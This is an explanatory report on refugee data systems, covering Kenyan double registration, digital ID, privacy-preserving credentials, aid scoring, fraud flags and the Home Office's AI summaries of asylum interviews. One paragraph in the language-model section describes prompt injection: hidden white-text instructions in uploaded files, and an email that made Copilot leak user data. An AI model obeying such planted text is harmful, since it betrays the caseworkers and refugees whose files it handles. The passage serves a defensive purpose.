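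The children discovered the consequences when they turned 18 and applied for national identity cards. Amina Saida was two when her parents moved to Dadaab in 2006. In 2022 a registrar found her fingerprints in the refugee database and told her that she was from Somalia, although she had brought her parents' Kenyan cards. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted that people in her position could not open a bank account or get a driving licence without an identity card. They also struggled to register a SIM card or find formal work.

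The government started vetting people in 2015 and again in 2019. Applicants had to prove that they were Kenyan, and some could not produce their grandparents' identity cards, which the committees demanded. Others passed but did not receive identity cards. In January 2022 the government decided to issue cards to 14,000 people in Garissa County, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *State resumes vetting exercise for double registered persons*, but many remained in the refugee database.

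By then Haki na Sheria, a human rights group in Garissa, and three affected people had gone to court. The High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) describes their cases. Sahal Abdi Amin's uncle had registered him at a camp in 2003, when he was eight. Amin left after four years, finished school and trained as a teacher. A vetting committee gave him a clearance letter in August 2020, but nobody removed his name from the database. Deka Muktar Gure, who also had a clearance letter, had registered herself when she was a single mother in need of food and medical care. Hamdi Muhumed had a Kenyan birth certificate and his mother's identity card, but no clearance letter.

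The government argued that the petitioners had caused their own problem and that false registration was a crime. It also said it needed time to keep foreigners from getting Kenyan cards. The petitioners said some 14,762 people in Garissa had already passed the vetting, along with more than 4,500 in neighbouring Wajir.

In January 2025 Judge John Onyiego ruled that a false registration, made out of desperation, could not take away citizenship by birth. He declared Amin and Gure citizens and ordered the authorities to remove them from the refugee database at once. He gave the authorities 60 days to remove everyone else who had passed the vetting. He refused to declare unvetted people citizens, but ordered the government to restart the vetting committees and begin screening within six months.

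The judge rejected the petitioners' claim that UNHCR had collected sensitive data without informed consent and given it to the government without assessing the risks. UNHCR took no part in the case. The judge compared the agency and the government's refugee department to twins who shared information for planning, and held that the petitioners had not proved a specific breach. He also excluded an expert report from Privacy International because nobody had asked the court's permission to file it. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether the transfer was lawful.

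Most of the judgment has had no effect so far. The government appealed, and in November 2025 Kenya's Court of Appeal suspended the orders until it decides the appeal (*Attorney General & 3 others v Initiative & 3 others*, 2025). The government had warned that rapid changes could disrupt registration, expose personal data and remove the wrong people. The judges accepted that the risks to national security and public money outweighed the harm of waiting, which they thought damages could relieve.

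The government's warning is somewhat convincing for people whom no committee has vetted, but much less so for Amin and Gure, whose cases officials had checked years earlier. Damages are also a poor substitute for an identity card, since they can't restore the years when someone could have studied or worked.

Kenya's refugee commissioner told Okata in April 2026 that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and still had 26,000 to process. Adan Gure said officials had vetted him in 2020 and promised him a card within three months. He was still waiting and hoped the High Court's ruling would help, but the Court of Appeal had suspended that ruling five months earlier. No decision on the appeal appears to have followed.

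Mwakilishi's *Kenyan High Court Upholds Citizenship Rights for Children of Mixed-Status Parents* (2025) reports that Judge Onyiego confirmed in July 2025 that a child born in Kenya with one Kenyan parent is a citizen even if the other parent is a refugee. A database that assigns a single status, "citizen" or "refugee", to a whole household can't record such a family correctly.

Kenya could have prevented much of the harm by requiring an official to review each fingerprint match within a deadline before anyone refused a card. It should also update both databases whenever it clears someone. Amin had the government's letter, but the registrar's computer still showed him as a refugee.

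Flags for suspected double registration also affect genuine refugees. UNHCR reports that such flags delayed resettlement from Kenya in 2025 because receiving states wanted more checks. Some of these refugees had moved between countries before or had documents showing mixed identities.

### Refugees in national digital identity schemes

Several African governments are now adding refugees to national identity schemes. This can help refugees use banks and phone companies, which often don't recognise refugee cards. In Rwanda, refugees with new cards told a news outlet that they could open their own bank accounts and buy SIM cards, according to Biometric Update's *Rwanda’s digital ID rollout expands access for refugees*. Rwanda changed its identity law in 2023 so that more vulnerable groups, including stateless people and children, could get biometric identification.

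Ethiopia is linking its digital ID, Fayda, to refugees' access to work. Fayda is one of the documents refugees may need for a work permit, and the country's Makatet inclusion strategy treats it as a way to make work permits and business licences easier to obtain, Biometric Update reports. UNHCR's representative in Ethiopia has described Fayda as important for a more efficient and inclusive aid response, according to *Ethiopia’s Digital ID System Trnasform Refugee Access to Essential Services* (2026), a report by the state news agency, ENA.

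Identity cards have improved access for refugees, but most of the evidence comes from officials and a few refugees who already have cards. It doesn't show how many applicants failed to get a card, or how many cardholders found a job. In Kenya, UNHCR found that fewer than 1% of refugees had a work permit despite a legal right to work. An identity card can remove one obstacle to work without making permits easier to get, employers more willing to hire or jobs less scarce.

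These schemes also make refugees easier for the state to find. If the same number appears in permit, bank, tax and phone records, an official with access to all four could learn where a refugee works, whom she pays and which phone she uses. Rwanda is collecting facial images, fingerprints and iris scans for a central database, and many refugees at its Mahama camp come from neighbouring Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo. A host government that wants better relations with a neighbour might use such a database to find that neighbour's critics among the refugees.

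Foreign governments sometimes seek help in reaching refugees. UNHCR reports that in 2025 Kenyan courts blocked a Turkish request for legal assistance that could have led to the forced return of a registered refugee. The case shows how much refugees' protection can depend on courts, since a database search made on behalf of a persecutor can't be distinguished from one made to serve a bank customer.

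Refusing to enrol refugees would protect them from some of these searches but leave many without a bank account or a phone in their own name. A better arrangement would give each service a different number for the same person, so that a bank and a phone company couldn't combine their records without the identity authority's help. Refugee status would stay in a separate database, and the authority would log every search and let an independent body inspect the log. Even this would offer limited protection from a government that controlled the authority and ignored the rules.

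### Proving a right to work without showing the file

A verifiable credential lets a refugee carry the answer instead of making the employer search a government database. It is a digitally signed statement, usually on a phone. Selective disclosure means that the holder can show some of the facts in the statement and keep the others hidden. One common method works as follows:

1. The labour ministry checks the woman's record and lists separate facts, such as her name, photograph, nationality, right to work and permit expiry date.
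2. For each fact, its computer adds a long random number and turns the two into a short code. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work backwards from the code.
3. The ministry digitally signs the list of codes, together with a public key that belongs to her phone. It sends her the signed list, the facts and the random numbers.
4. An employer's app asks for her photograph, right to work and expiry date. She approves, and her phone sends those three facts, their random numbers and the signed list.
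5. The app recalculates the three codes, finds them in the list and checks the ministry's signature. Her phone also signs a new random challenge, which shows that the credential has not simply been copied from another phone.

The employer sees a code for her nationality but not the nationality itself. Without the random number, the employer could calculate the codes for all of the world's roughly 200 nationalities and see which one was on the list.

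The credential can still reveal that she is a refugee if the refugee agency signs it, or if only refugees receive that type. The labour ministry would have to issue the same credential to every foreign worker to hide her refugee status, and citizens would have to use it too to hide that she is foreign. Two employers could also compare the signed lists they received and recognise the same woman. The ministry can prevent this by giving her many single-use copies, or by using a more advanced signature that lets her phone produce a fresh proof each time.

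The law may require workers to disclose more than the technology does. Türkiye's exemption form is valid only with a temporary protection card, so an employer who follows the current rules will learn the worker's status. Employers also need a worker's identity to register her with social security. A private check would be most useful before a job offer, when an employer might reject a worker for being a refugee.

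Cancelling a permit doesn't delete the credential from the worker's phone. The ministry could issue credentials that last only a week, but people without a reliable connection would keep losing proof of a valid permit. It could instead publish a list that uses a 0 or 1 to show whether each credential is still valid. For 100,000 permits, the list would be only 12.5 kilobytes. An employer's app could download the whole list, so the ministry wouldn't learn which worker the employer was checking. An app that had been offline for a month would still be using last month's list. If the ministry took 14 days to record a renewal, the new credential would also be 14 days late.

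If the woman loses her phone, the ministry has to recognise her before it can issue a replacement, so it still needs a record and perhaps her biometrics. When a family shares a phone, a husband who controls it can also control his wife's proof that she may work.

Selective disclosure does little to protect a refugee from someone who can force her to unlock her phone. A police officer may demand every fact, and an employer may refuse to hire anyone who hides their nationality. A work credential that left out nationality and refugee status would be safer, because she could not be forced to show facts it didn't contain. She would keep those details in a separate credential, preferably not on the phone she takes to work.

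Some employers will still want a card. The ministry could print a signed code on it that contains only a photograph, the right to work, its limits and an expiry date, and an inspector could check it even if the refugee has no phone. The refugee couldn't choose which facts to show, and the card could be out of date if the permit were cancelled. But it would suit a bakery with no computer better than an app, and it would reveal less than a refugee card.

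## Household records: re-identification, aid scoring and fraud flags

An aid agency's household records have to show who lives together, who depends on whom and who collects the food. Almost every such entry is personal data about at least two people, whereas a labour ministry can issue a work credential that describes only one.

UNHCR registers people in "cases", each usually a nuclear family headed by one member, the principal applicant. Washington, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *VAF Baseline Survey*, a study of Syrians living outside Jordan's camps, point out that several cases may share one apartment. A widow who lives with her brother's family may therefore have her own file, even though what she eats depends on his income.

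### One file, several people

A family's file may include the wife's medical needs and notes from an interview she gave alone. If her husband asks for a copy, the GDPR requires that giving it to him not harm the rights of others, so an NGO would have to remove what she said in confidence. But if a blacked-out page shows the date she visited the office, he could still work out that she had spoken to someone. It is safer to keep confidential interviews in a separate record that staff can't print with the household file.

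Some information should stay out of shared household data. Washington and colleagues report that agencies in Jordan left gender-based violence out of their home-visit data because the survey was a poor way to collect reports of it. This kept such reports out of a database that several agencies used, but it also meant that a score based on that database couldn't identify a woman who needed money to leave her husband.

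If a woman leaves her husband, staff need to open a new case for her before they record her new address. Otherwise he could learn it from the shared file or from a text message about the next payment. The children's records need the same care, since both parents may have a right to see them.

Splitting a case also costs money. According to UNHCR's *Basic Needs Cash Assistance Jordan Programme Assessment 2025* (2026), a family of four on the cash programme outside the camps gets 125 Jordanian dinars a month, and a family of two gets 110. If a couple separated and each took one of their two children, they could receive 220 dinars in total. The office therefore has a financial reason to ask for proof of the separation, which a woman who has just fled may not have.

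A daughter who turns 18 can make her own requests, but the file still contains what her parents said about her. She can ask staff to correct the record of her schooling or birth date. She has a weaker claim to see her father's account of his arrest, even if her own refugee status depends on it. Staff should also ask for her phone number, because any earlier messages about her data will have gone to a parent.

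### How a table without names identifies a family

Agencies remove names before sharing data with researchers, but the Centre for Humanitarian Data warns in *Statistical Disclosure Control* (2019) that the remaining quasi-identifiers can still identify someone. A neighbour might know that a couple has children aged 3, 8, 11 and 14. There are 5,985 possible sets of ages for four children under 18, so few other families in a camp are likely to match. Once the neighbour finds the right row, the other columns may reveal the family's debts or illnesses.

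A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, the neighbour will find at least five possible families. But if all of them have a child at work, the neighbour learns this about the family without knowing which record is theirs. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group of matching records to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail.

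Agencies also have to apply the test to whole households. A table may include hundreds of 14-year-old girls but only one with a particular set of brothers and sisters. *Case Studies (Illustrating the SDC Process)*, a set of worked examples for people who publish survey data, advises taking household structure into account when measuring re-identification risk.

The number of unique households can be surprisingly high. Suppose N households fall at random into M equally likely combinations of quasi-identifiers. The chance that none of the others shares a given family's combination is:

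(1 − 1/M)ᴺ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−N/M)

Ten family sizes, 20 districts of origin, 50 months of arrival and ten age bands for the head of the family give 100,000 combinations. If each of 20,000 households is equally likely to have any combination, the chance that no other household shares a given family's combination is about e^(−0.2), or 82%.

Real families are much less evenly spread. Suppose 90% fall into 1,000 common combinations and the other 10% are scattered across the remaining 99,000.

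| Households in the table | Unique if evenly spread | Unique if unevenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 82% | 10% |
| 500,000 | 0.7% | 6% |

Uneven data therefore lower the overall risk in the smaller table but raise it in the larger one. In both, nearly all the unique families have unusual combinations. Of the 2,000 unusual families in the smaller table, about 98% are unique. Very large families and families from small minorities remain at high risk even when the average risk is low.

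A survey protects families somewhat better than a complete register because most families aren't in it. For UNHCR's 2025 assessment in Jordan, a contractor interviewed 1,658 of 27,559 recipient families. A neighbour who found one matching row in a complete register would know that it belonged to the family next door, but with the survey he couldn't be sure unless he had seen the interviewer visit.

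### Preparing data for release

According to the Joint Data Center, UNHCR may move registration records from its internal library to its Microdata Library, which serves outside researchers, once staff have anonymised them. Survey data also need anonymising. UNHCR's *Organise Microdata for Social Scientist*, a guide for its analysts, suggests replacing a specific illness with a broader type, rounding numbers, or releasing only a sample. It also gives the example of publishing no figures for areas with fewer than 1,000 refugees.

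An analyst first measures how easily someone could re-identify each record, then changes the data and checks how much useful detail was lost. Legoupil's training material for humanitarian analysts lists several possible changes, including merging categories, deleting values, adding random noise and swapping values between records. The aim is to make both the risk of re-identification and the loss of information acceptably low. The UN's Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public data platform, checks survey data with a free program called sdcMicro, according to Pouye and Sahlu.

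Merging categories can greatly reduce the number of unique households. In the example above, merging 50 months of arrival into five periods and ten age bands into five would reduce the number of combinations to 5,000. If the 20,000 households were evenly spread across these combinations, a household's chance of being unique would fall from 82% to about 2%. But a researcher could no longer compare families that arrived just before and just after a border closed.

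### Differential privacy and small camps

k-anonymity depends on guessing correctly which details an outsider knows. Differential privacy avoids that guess by limiting how much any one household can affect what the agency publishes. A release method A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one household, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

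A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, adding a family to the database makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. An outsider who sees the result can therefore learn very little about whether the family was in the database or what its record contained.

The agency does this by adding random noise. For a count of households, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 households when ε is 0.1. If 2,000 households in a large camp include a pregnant woman, an error of 14 is less than 1%. In a small camp with 20 such households, the same error is 70%, which makes the figure useless for planning a clinic.

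If an agency publishes ten overlapping counts and divides the same ε equally among them, the noise in each rises to about 141. Protecting whole households in a count of people can require just as much noise, because adding a family of ten changes the count by ten.

UNHCR has used differential privacy to release registration data for the first time, as synthetic records, which are invented but keep the statistical patterns of the real ones. Kohli tested the method for UNHCR in *Differentially Private Synthetic Microdata*, and UNHCR found it particularly useful for complete registers. Synthetic records suit a study of family size across a whole country, but staff planning for a camp of 300 families would do better to use the real records under strict access rules.

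Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about large groups. A data release could protect each family's records and still show an armed group which camp houses most members of a minority.

### A formula for cash in Lebanon

Agencies also use named records to decide which families get cash. They can't reliably measure what every family spends, so they survey a sample and build a formula, called a proxy means test, that predicts spending from simpler facts.

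In 2018 UNHCR and WFP used one formula to allocate more than $380 million a year in aid to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Altındağ, O’Connell and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, describe how they built it from information that UNHCR already held. The possible inputs included:

- family size, the members' ages, and the age and sex of the head
- disability and medical conditions
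- education and previous occupation
- place of origin in Syria, year of arrival and district in Lebanon

The researchers linked these details to the spending of 4,364 surveyed households. They then used lasso to build a formula that predicts spending. Lasso keeps prediction errors small while limiting the total size of the formula's weights, which removes inputs that add little. The formula classed families as severely vulnerable if their predicted spending was below $87 per person a month. Whether an entry was missing could also be an input, so a gap in the file could change a family's score.

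Altındağ and colleagues list the possible inputs but not the final weights, so a family couldn't recalculate its own score. They report inclusion error, the share of selected families that were above the cut-off, and exclusion error, the share of families below the cut-off that the formula missed.

| Method | Inclusion error | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula using UNHCR's records | 30.9% | 26.7% |
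| Formula using a survey of homes and possessions | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Choosing 55% of families at random | About 50% | About 45% |

The last row is a rough calculation, based on about half of families being below the cut-off. The formula was clearly better than chance, but it missed more than a quarter of the poorest families. Three of the seven researchers worked for UNHCR, which could raise doubts about the results. But the researchers tested the finished formula on 521 families they hadn't used to build it, and both error rates were between 29% and 30%.

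Surveying every family would have led to slightly fewer mistakes. Altındağ and colleagues estimated that the survey would cost $5 million, enough to give cash to another 2,300 families. A formula based on the survey would have kept roughly that many poor families from being wrongly excluded, so using UNHCR's existing records was a reasonable choice. Adding one question about housing type would have closed most of the gap in accuracy.

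These error rates make no distinction between a family that spends $88 per person and one that spends $300, so some of the mistakes matter much less than others. But the rates are based on selecting about 55% of families, and the two main cash programmes reached only about 56,000 families, or 28% of the roughly 200,000 in Lebanon. Errors increase when an agency selects a smaller share, so mistakes in choosing those families were probably more common than the table shows.

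### What happened when WFP compared four formulas

A more recent trial in Lebanon used a formula with published weights, although the families were Lebanese citizens. WFP had to cut its food list from 58,501 households to 25,160. Baliki, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis*, report that it randomly assigned the households to four scoring methods. Three used statistical models to predict spending, food consumption or a wider measure of food insecurity. The other added up points based on rankings by 28 experts, including these:

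| Detail | Points |
|---|---|
| No income | +27 |
| Widowed, divorced or single head | +23.4 |
| Woman as head | +15 |
| Elderly head | +15 |
| At least one member aged 65 or over | +6.6 |
| Washing machine | −14 |
| Car, truck or bus | −27 |

On these details, a 70-year-old widow who heads a household and owns a washing machine gets 46 points. Owning an old car would reduce her score to 19. Her age counts twice, once as head of the household and once as a member over 65. She could add up her own score, but she couldn't tell whether it was high enough, because WFP kept the highest-scoring 43% in each group.

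Average food security and well-being were similar under all four methods, but 61% of households would have kept or lost their food aid depending on which method WFP used.

The points system did worse in some respects. It was more likely to cut off families with few possessions, and those families appealed more often. Losing food aid had serious effects whichever method was used. Families were eating less well and borrowing more after six months, and they still had less trust in aid agencies after a year. Telling some families six months in advance that they would lose aid didn't help.

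Half of the families that all four methods would have rejected appealed, compared with 62% of those that the three other methods would have kept. An appeal is therefore only weak evidence of a scoring mistake, but agreement between several methods is a good reason to look at a case again. Baliki and colleagues recommend combining methods, which WFP has begun to do in Lebanon.

Keeping an aid-scoring formula secret makes it harder for families to hide assets, such as a washing machine, before a home visit. But de Soye and Saghir (2026) argue in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* that secrecy about Lebanon's proxy means test has fuelled misinformation and tension between Lebanese and Syrians. Publishing the weights wouldn't settle every dispute, since the points system was the simplest to explain but drew the most appeals.

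### Appealing a score in Jordan

In Jordan's camps, every family gets UNHCR's basic cash aid without being scored. Outside the camps, a World Bank proxy means test ranks families by estimated poverty. Staff then apply further criteria, visit homes and check asylum-seeker certificates. A family whose certificate has expired is ineligible, however poor it is. UNHCR updates the list every quarter and helps families in ranked order as far as the budget allows.

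Scoring a whole household instead of each case can change the result. In UNHCR's 2018 survey in Jordan, nearly 500 cases that reported spending nothing lived with other cases. When analysts spread spending across the household, refugees looked less poor overall. This method may be more accurate if relatives share their money, but it could hurt a widow whose brother gives her nothing. An earlier UNHCR formula also used marital status and whether someone had entered Jordan officially, so a separation could affect a woman's score.

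Archived guidance from UNHCR told families in Jordan to phone a helpline to appeal, and to report any changes since their last home visit. In the 2025 assessment, about three-quarters of respondents knew how to reach the complaints service. But the interviewers spoke only to families already receiving cash, so the result doesn't show whether rejected families, who have the most reason to appeal, know how to do so.

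WFP has similar weaknesses. Its own evaluation (WFP, 2026) found that it checked eligibility and handled appeals unevenly. *WFP seeks urgent funding to sustain refugee operations in Jordan* (The Jordan Times, 2026) reported that WFP had ended general food aid in April for about 135,000 Syrians living outside the camps. Even a good appeals system could not have restored this aid, because the problem was a lack of money and not an incorrect score.

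### When an unusual record looks like fraud

UNHCR uses anomaly detection on registration, aid and resettlement data to find irregular records, which may be accidental duplicates or signs that someone has misrepresented their needs. UNHCR says it can do this in real time and so help aid reach the people who need it most.

Many irregular records have innocent explanations. Four families may give the same phone number because only one neighbour has a phone. A household may gain three children in a month because the children's parents have died. The couple in Jordan whose payments rise from 125 to 220 dinars may really have separated. UNHCR's *Fraud committed by forcibly displaced and stateless persons* defines fraud as intentionally misleading someone to obtain a benefit, so a person still has to establish intent after software finds an unusual record.

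UNHCR registers about 100,000 refugees a month. Its account of the tool gives no error rates, so the rates below are assumptions. If 1% of registrations are false and the tool catches 90% of them, it would correctly flag 900. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest registrations, it would produce 4,950 wrong flags. Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15%, would be correct.

| Assumed share of false registrations | Assumed share of honest ones flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
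|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 5% | 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |

Even the tool in the top row could be useful. Staff who checked the 5,850 registrations it flagged would find 900 false ones, while they would find only about 59 by checking the same number at random. The danger is that someone treats a flag as proof, or stops a family's aid before anyone has checked it.

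At half an hour per check, reviewing 5,850 flags would take about 2,900 hours a month, or roughly 20 full-time staff. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in ten of the mistaken flags, 495 honest people a month would have a false finding of fraud on their file.

UNHCR promises human oversight of its AI tools in general, but its account doesn't explain who reviews a flag on a refugee or whether aid continues in the meantime. More is known about resettlement, where UNHCR's *Resettlement Handbook* requires each operation to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to fraud. The officer in charge of resettlement must work with an anti-fraud specialist to carry them out. Those two could review the software's flags, but a family may lose months waiting, as refugees in Kenya did over suspected double registration. If staff simply accept every flag, the rules on automated decisions may also apply.

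UNHCR could measure the tool's error rates by mixing a random sample of unflagged records with the flagged ones and not telling reviewers which were which. Without the unflagged records, it can't know how many false registrations the tool misses. Hiding the flags would also make the reviews fairer, since a reviewer who expects to find fraud may see it in an honest mistake.

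## Language models that read, transcribe and summarise case files

Aid scores and fraud flags mostly use short entries in a file, such as family size or a phone number. A decision on refugee status depends far more on the prose in interview transcripts, witness letters, medical reports and caseworkers' notes. A language model can condense fifty pages of this prose into one, but it has to process the most sensitive pages in the file, and its summary may not reflect them accurately.

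### One request, step by step

Suppose a caseworker at an NGO wants a summary of a family's file before an appointment. The file contains a separate interview with each parent, a medical letter and a list of the children.

The program first needs the text, which the caseworker may upload or the program may find by searching the case database. To prepare for such searches, many systems cut every document into passages and turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They turn the request into numbers too, then pick the passages with the closest numbers. The search index usually stores the passages as well, so it is a second copy of the file. The search can also miss relevant passages. If the mother mentioned an arrest while answering a question about her schooling, a search for "reasons for fleeing" may skip her answer, and the summary will leave out the arrest.

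The program then combines the organisation's standing instructions, the passages and the caseworker's request into a prompt. It sends the prompt to a company that runs the model, or to a computer the organisation runs itself. The model writes the summary a few letters or a word at a time, choosing each piece based on what is likely to come next. Unless the organisation adds a separate check, nothing compares the finished summary with the transcript, so the summary can include a plausible date that nobody mentioned. Ordinary use does not change the model, so the family's details do not become part of it unless someone stores the text and later trains a model on it.

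| Step | Who can see the family's data | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| Upload or search | The caseworker and whoever administers the index | Until someone deletes the upload or the index entry |
| Prompt and model | The company running the model, or the organisation's technicians | Seconds or minutes in working memory |
| Summary on screen | The caseworker and anyone who can open the chat history | Until the user or a time limit deletes it |
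| Logs | The organisation's administrators, and sometimes the supplier's safety reviewers | Often 30 days at the supplier; the organisation sets its own limit |
| Copy saved to the file | Everyone with access to that part of the file | As long as the file exists |

Deleting logs quickly protects the family but makes mistakes harder to trace. The prompt may be gone after 30 days, while a wrong date in the saved summary stays for years. An organisation can save the model's name, the date and page references with each summary, so that someone can check it without keeping another copy of the interview.

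### What UNHCR and aid groups use

In its July 2026 explainer, UNHCR describes its staff assistant, SHAPE, as a secure internal platform but doesn't name the company that supplies the model or say how long prompts are kept. Staff also use AI to translate, summarise long documents and write meeting notes. Notes from a meeting about a difficult case could contain a refugee's name and history even if nobody opened the case file.

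The planned assistant in the Digital Gateway would come closer to personal records, because the portal is meant to give refugees their case information and appointments. The questions refugees ask it would also be sensitive. A woman who asks how to open a case separate from her husband's reveals that she may leave him, and he could find the conversation on a shared phone.

Interview transcription would process the most sensitive material. UNHCR conducts refugee status interviews containing about 75,000 hours of speech a year, and hopes to save staff time equivalent to up to one hour per interview. It also expects more accurate records and better rapport. Better rapport is plausible because an interviewer who doesn't have to type can look at the applicant. UNHCR's separate tool for finding delays is not meant to decide claims, but a faulty transcript could influence the person who does.

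Besides the danger of leaks, UNHCR's July explainer lists invented facts and bias as known weaknesses of the technology. Under its 2025 plans, UNHCR would carry out an impact assessment before building an AI tool and would prefer open-source software where feasible.

Charities use language models mainly to answer questions and translate. In its Signpost information service, the International Rescue Committee has tested an assistant that drafts replies for staff to check. Tarjimly, a translation charity, has built a tool that drafts translations of refugees' documents for human translators to correct. Neither task requires a whole case file, which limits what a leak could expose.

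Many aid workers also choose their own tools. For *How are humanitarians using Artificial Intelligence in 2025?*, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space surveyed 2,539 humanitarian workers. About 70% used AI at work daily or weekly, but fewer than a quarter said their organisation had a formal AI policy. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, and the survey doesn't show how many had entered refugees' details into AI tools.

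### How data can leak, and what the controls miss

A supplier may keep prompts to look for misuse of its model. A zero-retention contract makes this less likely. In May 2025, for example, a US judge hearing The New York Times' copyright claim against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. But such a contract doesn't cover the NGO's own logs, and it may not cover other services connected to the model, such as web search. The NGO also has to trust the supplier, because it can't inspect the supplier's servers.

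Training on inputs is a different risk, because a model can memorise unusual text and later repeat it to someone else. Business contracts commonly rule out such training, while consumer chatbots often train on conversations unless the user opts out. Britain's Home Office, which uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, has repeatedly said that its tool does not learn from users. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, objects in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that nobody has verified this. The Home Office's statement is probably true, since such business services normally work this way, but an applicant can't check it.

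Running a model on the organisation's own computers avoids both risks, but a small NGO then has to secure those computers itself, perhaps in an office that the police can search. The models it can afford to run may also be worse at the languages refugees speak.

Redaction removes names and case numbers before the text leaves the organisation. It works well for a request such as "shorten this letter about a missed appointment", but badly for an asylum interview, where a statement such as "my brother was the mayor and soldiers shot him at the market" identifies the family without a name. Removing the brother's job and the place of his death would also remove the reason for the claim.

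Inside the organisation, the main danger is a search that ignores access rights. The program may use an account that can open every file, even if the caseworker cannot. A search about a family could then return what the wife said in confidence about her husband. The program should check the caseworker's rights before it searches, and apply any change in those rights to the index at once. This control fails if someone set the rights wrongly, and it doesn't stop an authorised caseworker from saving a summary of the wife's interview in the shared household file. Each summary should therefore be at least as restricted as its most restricted source.

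Uploaded documents can contain hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white page. The model receives them along with the caseworker's request and may follow them. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass on data from its user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. An organisation can limit the damage by letting the model read only one file and preventing it from sending messages or opening links. The hidden text could still distort the summary, perhaps with an instruction to leave out a conviction or describe the applicant as unreliable.

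These controls don't protect a file that staff paste into a public chatbot. In March 2025 a contractor for a disaster agency in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It contained details of up to 3,000 people who had applied for help after floods, including addresses and some health information. The state government said it had found no evidence that the details had become public.

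Britain's borders inspectorate (ICIBI) found similar evidence in asylum work when it surveyed decision-makers in July 2025 for *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). Of 252 respondents, 38 (15%) said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones in interviews or decisions. Inspectors also found inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases.

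A ban on public chatbots is not enough to prevent leaks of case files. Blocking the websites on office computers helps, but a caseworker can still photograph a page with a personal phone and upload it to a chatbot. Staff have less reason to do this if they have an approved tool that does the same job, so refusing to provide any AI tool may increase the risk of a leak.

### What the Home Office trial measured

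The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is the most detailed public test of a language model on asylum files. The Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search (APS), finds and summarises official information about applicants' countries.

The Home Office tested its Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) tool in two offices for two eight-week periods in 2024. In the first period, 60 decision-makers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Decision-makers with the tool spent 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32%, which implies a review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a separate pilot, the Asylum Policy Search (APS) tool saved an average of 37 minutes per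 case.

Specialists checked every ACS summary before a decision-maker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. A later check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. The Home Office concluded that the tool did not appear to affect decision quality, but this result applies only to summaries that had passed a specialist's check. The 23-minute saving also doesn't include the specialists' time, so a service that repeated their checks would save less.

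The evidence on users' confidence in the summaries is limited. The Home Office reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries and that 42% thought the summaries contained the right amount of information. Only 26 people answered the survey, so these figures appear to represent six and eleven people. Participants logged their own cases, and the Home Office had not chosen the two offices to represent the rest. It also had too few cases to test whether the tool affected some groups of applicants differently.

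The summaries didn't give page references, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved less time as a result. Anyone who doubted a date had to search the whole transcript for it.

### What happened after the trial

The Home Office put APS into use in all its asylum offices by July 2025 and ACS in April 2026. A minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that nobody can use ACS to make the decision. But the Home Office does not require decision-makers to check ACS's output against its source, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

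Specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July 2026, as the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported:

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 45 (22%) |
| Failed a second check | Not reported | 30 of the 56 re-examined (15% of the 203) |

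If the Home Office chose the 203 at random, the 15% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from slightly above the pilot's 9% to more than twice that. The two checks may also have used different standards.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) explains the live test, based on information that the Home Office released. A summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case or give it 2 or lower for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a low score for this doesn't fail it. A readable, accurate summary that left out an applicant's torture could therefore pass, unless the specialist decided that the omission made it useless.

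Illingworth and Open Rights Group estimate that the 203 checks covered about 0.3% of cases. This assumes about 70,000 summaries, based on the Home Office's monthly caseload. The Home Office hasn't published the real number, which could be much lower because a case may not get a new summary every month. But even with 7,000 summaries, specialists would have checked only about 3%.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Neither figure proves the tools failed, because the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, leaving fewer cases to decide, and staffing or the mix of cases may have changed too.

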